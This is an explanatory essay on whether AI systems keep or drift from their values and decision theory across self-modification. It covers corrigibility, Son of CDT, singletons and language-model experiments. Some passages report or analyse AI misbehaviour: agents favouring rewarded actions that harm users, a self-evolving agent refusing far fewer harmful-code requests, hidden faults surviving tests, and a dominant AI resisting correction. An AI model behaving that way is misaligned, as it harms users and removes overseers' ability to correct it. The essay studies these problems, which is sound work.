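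Dai raises a different objection in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), which is that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. People can give too much weight to the ideology of their time, or refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs. Suppose a corrigible AI stays within 0.02 of what its overseer wants, but the overseer is 0.3 away from what they would want if they had made no mistakes. The AI could then be up to 0.32 away, and correcting it further towards the overseer would not help. Christiano's conclusion requires k to be below 1 for the human and the AI together. Dai adds that if it is, other approaches to safe AI would benefit too, so the argument would not favour corrigibility in particular.

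A commenter answered that people and AI systems might remove mistakes faster than they introduce new ones, provided they look for flaws in their own reasoning. The commenter expected a random walk if there was no shared target to correct towards. This is the model with k = 1 and errors in random directions. The commenter also guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A single k would then be misleading, because an AI might keep correcting its view of what people enjoy while its view of how to count copies of a person drifted further with each rewrite. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that at most three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

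*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that correction will stop too soon. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The builders will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which they can't test on a lake. Developers likewise fix the faults they can see in an AI, and then have nothing left to learn from. Training may even remove the visible sign of a fault and leave its cause in place. The AI can help look for faults, but it too has to guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met.

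This means k is below 1 for visible errors and at least 1 for hidden ones. Suppose half of each new error is hidden, and k is 0.5 for the visible half and 1 for the hidden half. After 100 rewrites, the visible distortion is 0.01 and the hidden distortion is 0.5, so the AI would appear in tests to have hardly changed.

According to the essay, corrigibility built up by this kind of trial and error would almost certainly fail under the new conditions. This estimate comes from imagining how a future AI might work inside and counting the faults that testing could miss. The essay acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the danger and that every fault developers fix improves the odds somewhat. Christiano calls his own argument informal and doesn't expect it to convince everyone.

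None of these works measures k. In principle, a researcher could plant a known distortion in an AI, let the AI build its successor, and measure how much remained. If the successor had a different decision theory, the researcher would first need a measure of distortion that didn't count every change in the AI's choices as a change in its preferences.

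## What experiments with language models show

Nobody appears to have tested passing a language model's preferences to a successor with a different decision theory, but researchers have tested parts of this. Some have tested which decision theory a model favours, or trained a model to favour a different one. Others have passed a preference from one model to another, or tracked how a model's behaviour shifts as it learns from its own output.

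A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers have to infer its decision theory from its answers.

### Which decision theory models favour

DTBench is a test of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have a correct answer, and random guessing gets 40% of these right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

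In 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post that follows up their work, adds that one-boxing also went with higher scores on general tests. Models have since come close to the top of the scale. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Anthropic found the same link between capability and sympathy for evidential decision theory (EDT) when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) mention in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

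This correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads models to EDT. Stronger models may have learned more from forums such as LessWrong, where a 2013 survey found one-boxing about nine times as popular as two-boxing. Some answers counted as support for EDT may also come from models that favour functional decision theory (FDT), since both theories recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In 100 trials each, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol named FDT as the correct theory every time.

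Weaker models may choose the answer of evidential decision theory (EDT) because they can't work out what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, gave 64 problems to 15 models and collected 5,760 responses. On average, 84% of the responses supported EDT. But the models correctly answered 94% of the questions about EDT and only 49% of those about CDT.

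The LessWrong post reports an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. The test also included a problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, which has the same structure as the problem about the parasite that makes people fond of cats. Six models chose to smoke, and one declined to answer. A simple EDT agent would not smoke, so one-boxing and smoking together fit FDT best. However, each model was asked only a few times, and these problems are so well known that the models may have been repeating published answers.

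The author then reduced the possible $1,000,000 in box B to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. But EDT itself recommends switching if the predictor is right 99% of the time:

- B alone: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same totals as DeepSeek but still took one box, which none of CDT, EDT or FDT recommends at 99% accuracy.

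### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, as a score from 0% to 100%, and had it choose ten times at each score.

Suppose the players each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. A CDT agent that cares only about its own points defects whatever the score. An EDT agent might take the score s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is then worth s − (1 − s) points and defecting 2(1 − s), so the agent cooperates if s is above 75%. If it instead assumes that the other player matches its choice with probability s and otherwise defects, the threshold is 50%.

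Six of the nine models behaved broadly like this EDT agent. They always defected at a score of 0% and began to cooperate every time at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but this fell to zero at higher scores. The oldest model, GPT-4o, chose roughly at random.

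The wording of the prompt also mattered. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured how different the players were rather than how similar, although both give the same information. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. An agent with a settled decision theory would not change its choice because of a rewording, so such a model may not have one decision theory that a successor could keep or replace.

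Few of these questions are about another AI's decision theory, but a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes one that is. A programmer asks an assistant whether she should have any concerns about a machine-learning program, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more like CDT than EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked four times whether the assistant must warn her, and it answered "No" each time. The commenter points out that the answer depends not only on which decision theory the model prefers but also on other things, such as what an assistant owes its user.

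### Training a model towards CDT

Training can change a model's decision theory even if its developers don't intend it to. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of itself, with the payoffs given above. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer earned the average number of points it would get against the other 15.

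Suppose the model cooperates in 90% of its answers. With a large enough group, a cooperating answer averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, and a defecting one averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training reinforces answers that score above the average, so it favours defection. Once every answer defects, the model earns nothing, although always cooperating would have earned it 1 point each time.

After 70 training steps, the model named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The model still got almost 90% of the capability questions right, so it hadn't simply forgotten how these theories work. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 trials.

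A CDT agent that can rewrite itself has reason to stop using CDT with future predictors, but here training pushed a model towards CDT. These results are compatible because the model did not choose the change. The training procedure scored each answer against a fixed set of other answers, so it did not reward a general habit of cooperating for its effect on all of them. The researchers don't know how large the effect would be in commercial training. Such training is unlikely to use such direct examples, and the effect may be easy to correct.

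The experiment also doesn't separate a change of decision theory from a change of preference. Cooperating in this game lowers a player's score by 1 point and raises its twin's by 2, whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent that valued the twin's points as much as its own would cooperate. Rewarding defection may have taught the model CDT, or taught it to care less about its twin, or both. Seven of the 24 answers that switched to CDT were about predictors, and caring less about a twin wouldn't easily explain those. They are good evidence that the model's view of decision theory changed, but they don't show that its concern for others stayed the same.

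### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up another's preference from data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

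Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different starting models. A simplified version of the mathematics explains why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, and that the teacher's weights have since moved a small distance in some direction u. Let the matrix J describe how a model's output on the training data changes when its weights change. The two models' outputs then differ by an amount proportional to Ju. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights along JᵀJu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The part of this step that lies along u is proportional to:

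uᵀJᵀJu = |Ju|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J, so the argument fails. The student may then learn to produce the same numbers through changes unrelated to cats.

Later work found the effect fragile even between models with the same starting point. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) mainly used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B, with 10,000 lists of numbers in each dataset. They trained the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. A setting called the rank limits how complex a change the new weights can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not see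 it at all in Llama 3.1.

The transfer of a preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Without training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers, but only if the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, it did so in 12.9%.

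If a student model favours wolves only when its instructions contain certain words, it may just have learned to give a particular answer in that context. It is unclear whether it has acquired a preference, in the sense of something it is trying to bring about.

These results suggest that an AI can't rely on its ordinary output to pass its preferences to a successor. If the successor starts from a different model, the mathematical argument gives no reason to expect any transfer, so the AI would have to convey its preferences explicitly. A successor that starts from the same model might pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on, though apparently only under some kinds of training. None of these experiments tests whether a student model can pick up a decision theory this way.

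### Repeated self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they work. In one experiment, two models with 7 billion weights repeatedly invented coding problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested them on a standard set of harmful requests every 10 steps for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses gradually fell. The measurements can't distinguish new errors from the growth of old ones.

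An agent can also change without training. In another experiment, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that worked. With these notes in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore its original behaviour. Repairing a model whose weights have changed is harder unless somebody has kept a copy of the original.

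Shao and colleagues also gave leading models of 2025 records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback even though it harmed users or the business. For example, when a patient had been shot, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The agent may have come to value good feedback over the patient's health, or it may have concluded from the records that reassurance works.

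Newer studies follow models over several generations, each trained on text that the previous one wrote. They measure language quality instead of values, usually by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares such models with others that kept training on real text. By the fifth generation, the perplexity of the small Pythia-160M was 2.13 times that of its comparison model, and the perplexity of the larger Gemma-2-2B was 1.46 times that of its own. The models trained on real text changed much less, which suggests that a regular supply of real text limits the drift.

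Errors might pass between generations through the weights or through the text. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) separates the two by restarting from the same original model in each of ten generations, so that only the text can carry errors forward. *Break Step* (2026) compares restarting from the original model with continuing from the predecessor's weights for one model, StableLM-2-1.6B. Perplexity after three generations was about the same either way, and it then stayed level until the fifth. Of the eight models in the study, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations.

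A model's preferences and the quality of its writing can change independently, so experiments on writing quality may not show what happens to preferences. If preferences did behave like writing quality, starting each successor from a clean copy of the original model would not protect them as long as the training text came from its predecessors. No published study appears to track a model's values over several generations of self-training.

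AI systems already contribute to their successors, but the evidence comes mainly from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, rates Mythos 5 well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development, and reports that outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes that model as "not close to substituting for" the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic trained all three models partly on data generated by other models, so earlier systems shape later ones, though people still direct the work. It also reports that Opus 5 asks more often than earlier models for ways to give input, such as being consulted on its successor's development.

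### An experiment that could be run

No published experiment appears to have changed a model's decision theory and measured its other preferences before and after. The work on Kimi K2.6 comes closest, but its additional checks mainly test the model's opinion of LessWrong. A commenter on the post asked whether the trained model's sense of ethics had also deteriorated.

A researcher could test this as follows:

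1. Measure a model's preferences using choices about which CDT, EDT and FDT agree, such as whether to spend $10 of its own budget to give a stranger $15. Use many wordings, include real tasks as well as questions, and record the probabilities the model assigns.
2. Train one copy towards CDT and another towards EDT. Use Newcomb problems with a predictor and no second player, so that the training doesn't also reward the model for caring less about others.
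3. Train a third copy for equally long on problems where the theories agree. This shows how much the model's preferences change under any training.
4. Check that the first two copies apply their new theories to unfamiliar problems, and that they still understand the theory they have given up.
5. Repeat the measurements from step 1 on all three copies.

Suppose the original model helps the stranger in 70% of cases, the third copy in 66% and the CDT copy in 50%. About 4 points of the CDT copy's 20-point fall would then come from training in general. The other 16 could come from CDT itself or from something else in the Newcomb problems, such as constant talk of maximising money. Instilling CDT in another copy by different means, such as philosophical essays, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

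The probabilities matter because a model might swap a belief for a value and still make all the same choices, as in the example of an agent that could go Left or Right. Questions about copies of the model need separate treatment because its original preferences may not determine how to count the copies.

This design measures the side effects of training, but an AI that replaces itself would also choose what to pass on. The researcher could tell the original model that its successor will follow CDT, ask it to write the successor's instructions, and test whether the successor makes the trade-offs the original would make. To test several handovers, each successor could write instructions for the next. Repeating the test with successors built from a different starting model would show whether the instructions alone are enough to pass on the preferences.

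## Whether a single dominant AI could correct its own values later

Researchers who retrain a copy of a language model and dislike the result can delete it and start again. Nobody could do that to an AI that controlled the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A world government or a dictator could fill that position, and so could an AI. If an AI did, a small distortion in its values might last as long as the AI itself. The argument runs as follows:

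1. No outside power can overrule a singleton.
2. A singleton protects the goals it has.
3. A distortion built into those goals doesn't look like an error from the inside.
4. The distortion is therefore permanent.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true almost by definition, so the main doubt is whether an AI would ever become a singleton. Rivals wouldn't necessarily help, though. If they could overrule the AI, they would push it towards their own values, not the ones its makers intended. They might exploit a tendency to give in to threats until the AI got rid of it, but they would have no reason to fix an odd view about how to count copies of a person. The premise fails if people keep real control over the AI, because they are then part of the decision-maker and can change their minds.

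The second premise is Omohundro's argument that an AI will tend to preserve its goals, and it is stronger for a singleton than for other AIs. Miller and colleagues expected an AI to rewrite its utility function mainly to influence others who could inspect it, and a singleton has nobody it needs to influence. The premise is weaker for an AI that is still working out what it values, since it has no settled goals to protect. An AI might also fail to protect its goals from copying errors, but random errors are unlikely to cancel the original distortion.

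Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of mistake. An AI that believes 17 × 23 is 401 will eventually correct itself, because accurate arithmetic is useful for almost any goal. An AI that cares too little about the suffering of simulated people has no such reason to change. It might predict its makers' objections exactly and still not want to act on them.

A mistaken decision theory falls between the two. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent corrects how it deals with future predictors but sees nothing to correct in how it deals with early ones. Becoming more powerful or intelligent doesn't move the cut-off between early and future predictors.

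So the argument works for distortions that the AI endorses on reflection, provided that its makers have lost control of it.

### What drift would cost, and for whom

Nesov has argued that people should care a great deal about preventing such changes. Another participant in the discussion summarised his view as an inequality, in which U is our present utility function:

U(our descendants keep U) ≫ U(our descendants' values drift)

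Here ≫ means "astronomically more than". Both sides use U, so the inequality doesn't compare one agent's satisfaction with another's. The gap is supposed to be so large because powerful agents push the world far towards whatever they value, and may leave little room for anything else.

A critic answered that a good future need not maximise a fixed function known in advance. Some people want their descendants to work out ideals of their own, and by those people's present values, a future without change would be a failure. The critic accepted that there was no point arguing with Nesov about what he values, but suspected that Nesov might be misreading his own values.

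Even if Nesov is right about drift in general, the size of the loss depends on which values change. An AI that slightly overvalues comfort relative to adventure might build nearly the world its makers would have chosen. One that doesn't care whether anybody is conscious might fill the world with machines that feel nothing, an outcome its makers would consider worthless.

The loss also depends on whose preferences count as the original. In the simple model of errors over many rewrites, if the makers' preferences are at 0 and the first AI's are at 0.3, a successor at 0.3 has no distortion relative to the AI. The AI will approve of it, but the makers would reject it. A successor at 0.1 would suit the makers better, but the AI would count it as distorted by 0.2 and refuse to build it. The better the AI is at protecting its preferences, the less likely a later version is to drift closer to what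 the makers wanted.

A change of decision theory can produce this kind of disagreement even if the makers got the utility function exactly right. If makers who accept functional decision theory (FDT) build an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT), the successor it chooses will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem against predictors that made their predictions before the switch. The agent considers that successor faithful, but the makers think it kept the part of CDT they most wanted to remove.

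### The case for settling decision theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which originally called itself the Singularity Institute, imagined an AI that would start with many flawed parts and replace them as it improved. In an online discussion of this history, somebody asked why such an AI wouldn't replace a flawed decision theory too.

One answer was that decision theory has "multiple fixpoints", meaning that self-improvement can end at more than one theory. An AI that starts with CDT ends up with Son of CDT, not FDT. As with utility functions, designers may want a decision theory that an AI won't acquire just by becoming more competent.

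Another participant concluded that decision theories are more like values than empirical beliefs, since intelligent agents needn't converge on the same one. A third strongly disagreed, arguing that beliefs don't always converge either, because an agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of zero will never come to believe it. This participant guessed that most real minds would end up with similar decision theories, as they do with beliefs, but wasn't confident. On either view, designers have a reason to choose an AI's starting decision theory carefully, unless they know that the AI will converge on the right one.

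In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) warn more broadly that standard causal reasoning seems good enough to support an AI more intelligent than humans, and that such an AI could systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were right. A bad decision theory therefore might not make the AI noticeably less capable. They add that if an AI becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on how well the first version reasoned about the rewrites.

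Soares and Fallenstein also thought it much riskier to give AI systems a task that people can't yet define than one they can. An automated engineer could safely help with computer vision even if its own sight was poor, since people know what they want from vision. But somebody who had never heard of probability theory could ask an AI for good ways to revise confidence in claims and would struggle to tell whether it had answered the right question. On this view, asking an AI to find "the best decision theory" is similar.

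According to a later defence of MIRI's work, the main worry was that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, rather than that somebody would build CDT into an AI by mistake. The odd advice that CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) give was a sign of this misunderstanding. On this view, it would be fine for an AI to come to reason correctly without anyone having planned it, as long as the AI was safe and people could still understand the properties that made it safe.

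### An AI that acts only once

In 2010, participants in a LessWrong discussion, *friendly ai research and taskification*, argued about whether a designer could avoid the problem. Yudkowsky had put a "reflective decision theory", meaning one that covers an agent modifying the part of itself that makes modifications, at the top of his list of theoretical tasks. Another participant gave self-modification a low priority, on the grounds that one could think of an AI as a machine that acts only once.

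The designer gives this machine a utility function, a prior and a complete description of itself. The machine then searches for the best single action and performs it. In a more general version, the action is to output a program that will run next. The machine never observes anything and never makes a second choice, so its goals cannot drift later. If the next program needs to protect its hardware or rewrite itself, the machine has to work out how.

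The proposal's defender said that it handled stable goals "pretty much automatically". A critic who agreed with Nesov replied that the proposal only hid the problem, which the defender admitted not understanding. According to the critic, the defender hoped that the AI would solve it but described no algorithm known to do so.

The critic seems to be right about decision theory. The machine has to score candidate programs to choose its successor, and it scores them with its decision theory. A machine that counts only causal effects will output Son of CDT, with a cut-off at the moment of launch. Acting once protects the machine from one kind of loss, because it decides how to respond to every later coin toss before seeing any of the results. But any error in its utility function or prior passes uncorrected to the successor.

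### The case for leaving it until later

Garrabrant complained that an agent such as Son of CDT is hard to reason about, because one first has to work out what its parent would build. He also found it unmotivated, because someone with good reasons to like the successor would presumably have described it without mentioning the parent.

Christiano replied that if we trust an agent X to make decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. He agreed that researchers would learn more by thinking about X than about its successor, but he didn't see why this made building X a problem.

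His reply is convincing against the complaint that the successor is opaque, but less so for someone who trusts X about almost everything and distrusts it about early predictors. While the makers can still replace X, that flaw harms them only through what X loses in the meantime. The flaw becomes permanent once X has written a successor that nobody can overrule.

Christiano accepted that a poor decision theory would do some harm, but he considered other problems far more pressing, such as how to make an AI's search for plans safe and how to make it learn as intended when people can check only a few of its answers. He thought failure on these problems was much more likely to kill everyone by default. He also thought that researchers could make progress on them now, that progress on decision theory would do little to help, and that a better understanding of AIs limited to particular tasks might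 well make the decision theory unnecessary.

Michael Cohen said in a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would have a more than 99% chance of bringing about a good outcome for humanity. He knew it wouldn't remain a CDT agent for long, but he trusted whatever it turned itself into.

Yudkowsky thought the first advanced AI could run CDT if it thought only about things nearby in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every field, and couldn't rewrite itself freely. He argued that designers needed to understand a more advanced decision theory to know which of these restrictions to impose. But he expected an unrestricted CDT agent to lose almost all the possible gains from dealing with agents that ran logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT.

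### Bargaining with a son of CDT

His example was the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal and knows that the second player will refuse anything below $9.99. It offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, since one cent is better than nothing.

Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't turn itself into something tougher before any rival existed. Yudkowsky answered that the rival would ignore the attempt and still demand $9.99 from whatever the agent had built. The CDT agent foresees this and treats the rival's policy as something it can't affect. A successor that insisted on an even split would then get nothing, while one that gave in would get a cent, so the agent builds one that gives in. The rival makes the demand because it can work this out from the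 original program, as the researcher did in retro-blackmail.

The rival therefore has to know where the successor came from. Linda Linsefors pointed out that the successor could try to hide its history, or at least leave the rival unsure of it.

Cohen also doubted that a rival could define which agents were the CDT agent's offspring. If it counted every agent created after some CDT agent had existed, it would have to bully everyone, because some humans have already reasoned by CDT. If it counted every agent that a CDT agent had helped to create on purpose, an FDT system would also qualify if one of its engineers, or an engineer's parent, had followed CDT, so installing FDT would give no protection. He added that punishing an agent for its ancestry makes the problem unfair in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares use when they set unfair problems aside.

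Yudkowsky replied that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm whose properties are as well defined as CDT's. Ancestry may also matter less than Cohen supposed. A rival gains from its demand only if the demand changes what somebody builds. If engineers would have installed FDT no matter what the rival did, the rival has nothing to exploit, even if the engineers themselves all take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On that reading, the rival responds to a predicted choice, so the problem is still fair.

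Cohen also argued that an AI brings about a good outcome only if it can ensure that nobody ever builds anything able to challenge it. Once it has done that, he argued, it has no dangerous rivals to bargain with, so a better decision theory adds nothing. If he is right, the dominance that would make a mistaken decision theory permanent would also remove most of the agents that could exploit the mistake. The argument doesn't cover the period before the AI becomes dominant, or agents it can never reach.

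### Agents out of reach

Some people think an AI could cooperate with agents so far away that no signal can pass between them. Each would do something the other values, because they reason similarly and each treats its own choice as determining the other's. The AI could never check whether the other agent had done its part. A CDT agent and all its descendants ignore such correlations between choices.

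In the discussion of a longer essay by Cohen, a commenter said that building a CDT agent might be a catastrophic loss, because they thought most of the value we could create lies in places we can't causally affect. Cohen answered that nothing we do improves those places. He compared trying to improve them to trying to change mathematics, and thought that even 0.1% of AI safety resources would be too much to spend on it. He accepted that he would defect against an exact copy of himself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though he would rather have been someone who didn't. The commenter would cooperate, and didn't think this required changing mathematics.

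How much is at stake depends heavily on whether cooperation with distant agents can work. Suppose an aligned AI can secure 100 units of value in the region it controls, and such cooperation would add another 900 if it works at all. Someone who gives it a 1% chance of working expects an AI using CDT to forgo 9 units out of 109, or about 8%. Someone who gives it a 50% chance expects a loss of 450 out of 550, or about 82%. Someone who thinks it impossible expects no loss.

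The risk of blackmail depends more on whether other agents can threaten the AI. A singleton that runs Son of CDT can still lose money to anyone who has a copy of its original code and something to threaten it with. The old code is of little use to a blackmailer if the AI has removed every serious threat, but the code, or a good guess at it, could become useful again if the AI later meets another civilisation of similar strength.

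Designers who want to choose a decision theory before they build anything also have to decide which theory is right. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a long-running split between the community around LessWrong, where many people take FDT very seriously, and academic decision theorists, who do not.

This split may matter less to a designer than to a philosopher. *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects an agent's success as a test of its rationality, but a designer who wants an AI to do well can judge it by its success without calling it rational. One-boxers and two-boxers could then agree on which decision theory to install for dealing with future predictors, though not for dealing with predictors who had already studied the designer.

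### Ways to keep a mistake repairable

An AI's makers could define its goal as whatever they would want on reflection, instead of writing their values down. The AI would then have a reason to treat a difference between its present goals and theirs as an error, so the third premise would no longer hold for most distortions. It would still hold for distortions in the definition itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI that is uncertain about morality and learns from people would resist changes to the framework it learns by, even if that framework was flawed.

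The definition could also cover decision theory. One suggestion is that an AI should avoid acts that make sense only under decision theories its makers might reject, and should help them decide which theory they accept. Dai wanted the AI to judge a new theory by "doing philosophy", as humans do, rather than by the theory it already has. A CDT agent that judges by CDT will always arrive at Son of CDT, but a philosopher who starts out favouring CDT can be persuaded to give it up. Dai preferred this approach because progress in decision theory is slow and people are unlikely to solve every relevant problem in time.

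Yudkowsky objected to this kind of plan in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and that anyone who had the procedure could probably find the answer with little computing power. He compared the plan to a claim that somebody had written a program that could solve the problem of free will but needed a thousand years of processor time. Dai has argued for the opposite view, but he agrees that an AI might do philosophy badly, for example by failing to work out how long to think before it commits.

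Openness to outside correction addresses the first premise instead. As long as the makers can change the AI, somebody can overrule it. But an AI strong enough to control the world can be corrected only if it is willing, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that penalties would make it willing. An AI penalized for deceiving people has an incentive to find ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition of deception. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a way of reasoning that never gives the AI that incentive, but they had only small test problems to offer. Christiano hopes that corrigible systems will repair themselves, which would help here if he is right, but this relies on people still being around and knowing what to correct.

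Correctability may also conflict with updateless reasoning. Nesov observes that an ordinary goal is defined separately from the world, whereas a corrigible agent must look at the world to learn its goal. An updateless agent chooses as if it hadn't yet looked, so it can have only a rough idea of its goal. In different possible worlds it will learn different things about what its makers want, so its versions in those worlds will have different preferences.

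He proposes that the early agent work out a bargain between these versions, as if they were members of a coalition. They could then make the sort of exchange that Ngo imagined between the lollipop-maximiser and the paperclip-maximiser. A version that stopped listening to the early agent would leave the coalition, which naturally limits how updateless the whole agent is. Nesov expects such agents to be less coherent than ordinary updateless ones, and his outline doesn't specify when a version should leave. The AI's makers might also object, because even after they told it what they want, it could spend resources on what they would have wanted in a world that doesn't exist.

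The last remedy is to delay building anything that could become a singleton and use more limited systems in the meantime. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes several, including AIs that only answer questions and AIs that rewrite themselves very little or not at all, so that people mostly know what algorithms they run. A mistake in such a system's decision theory needn't be permanent, because its makers can switch it off and build another.

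Limited systems might also help solve the remaining problems. In a discussion with Dai, one participant reasoned that if 10 to 50 people could make AI safe within 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, working 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in under a month. Dai objected that people could check very little of the work in that time. He also expected the AIs to be better at technical problems than at predicting what people would conclude about philosophical ones, so they might speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI.

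Delay also requires other developers to wait. Dai thought worldwide agreement implausible and put most of his hope in one group getting far enough ahead to choose its own pace. Yudkowsky wanted the first limited AI to carry out some task that would stop the next, unaligned one from destroying the world three months later. A group that could do that would have much of the power that makes a singleton dangerous, but people would still make the decisions and could revise them.
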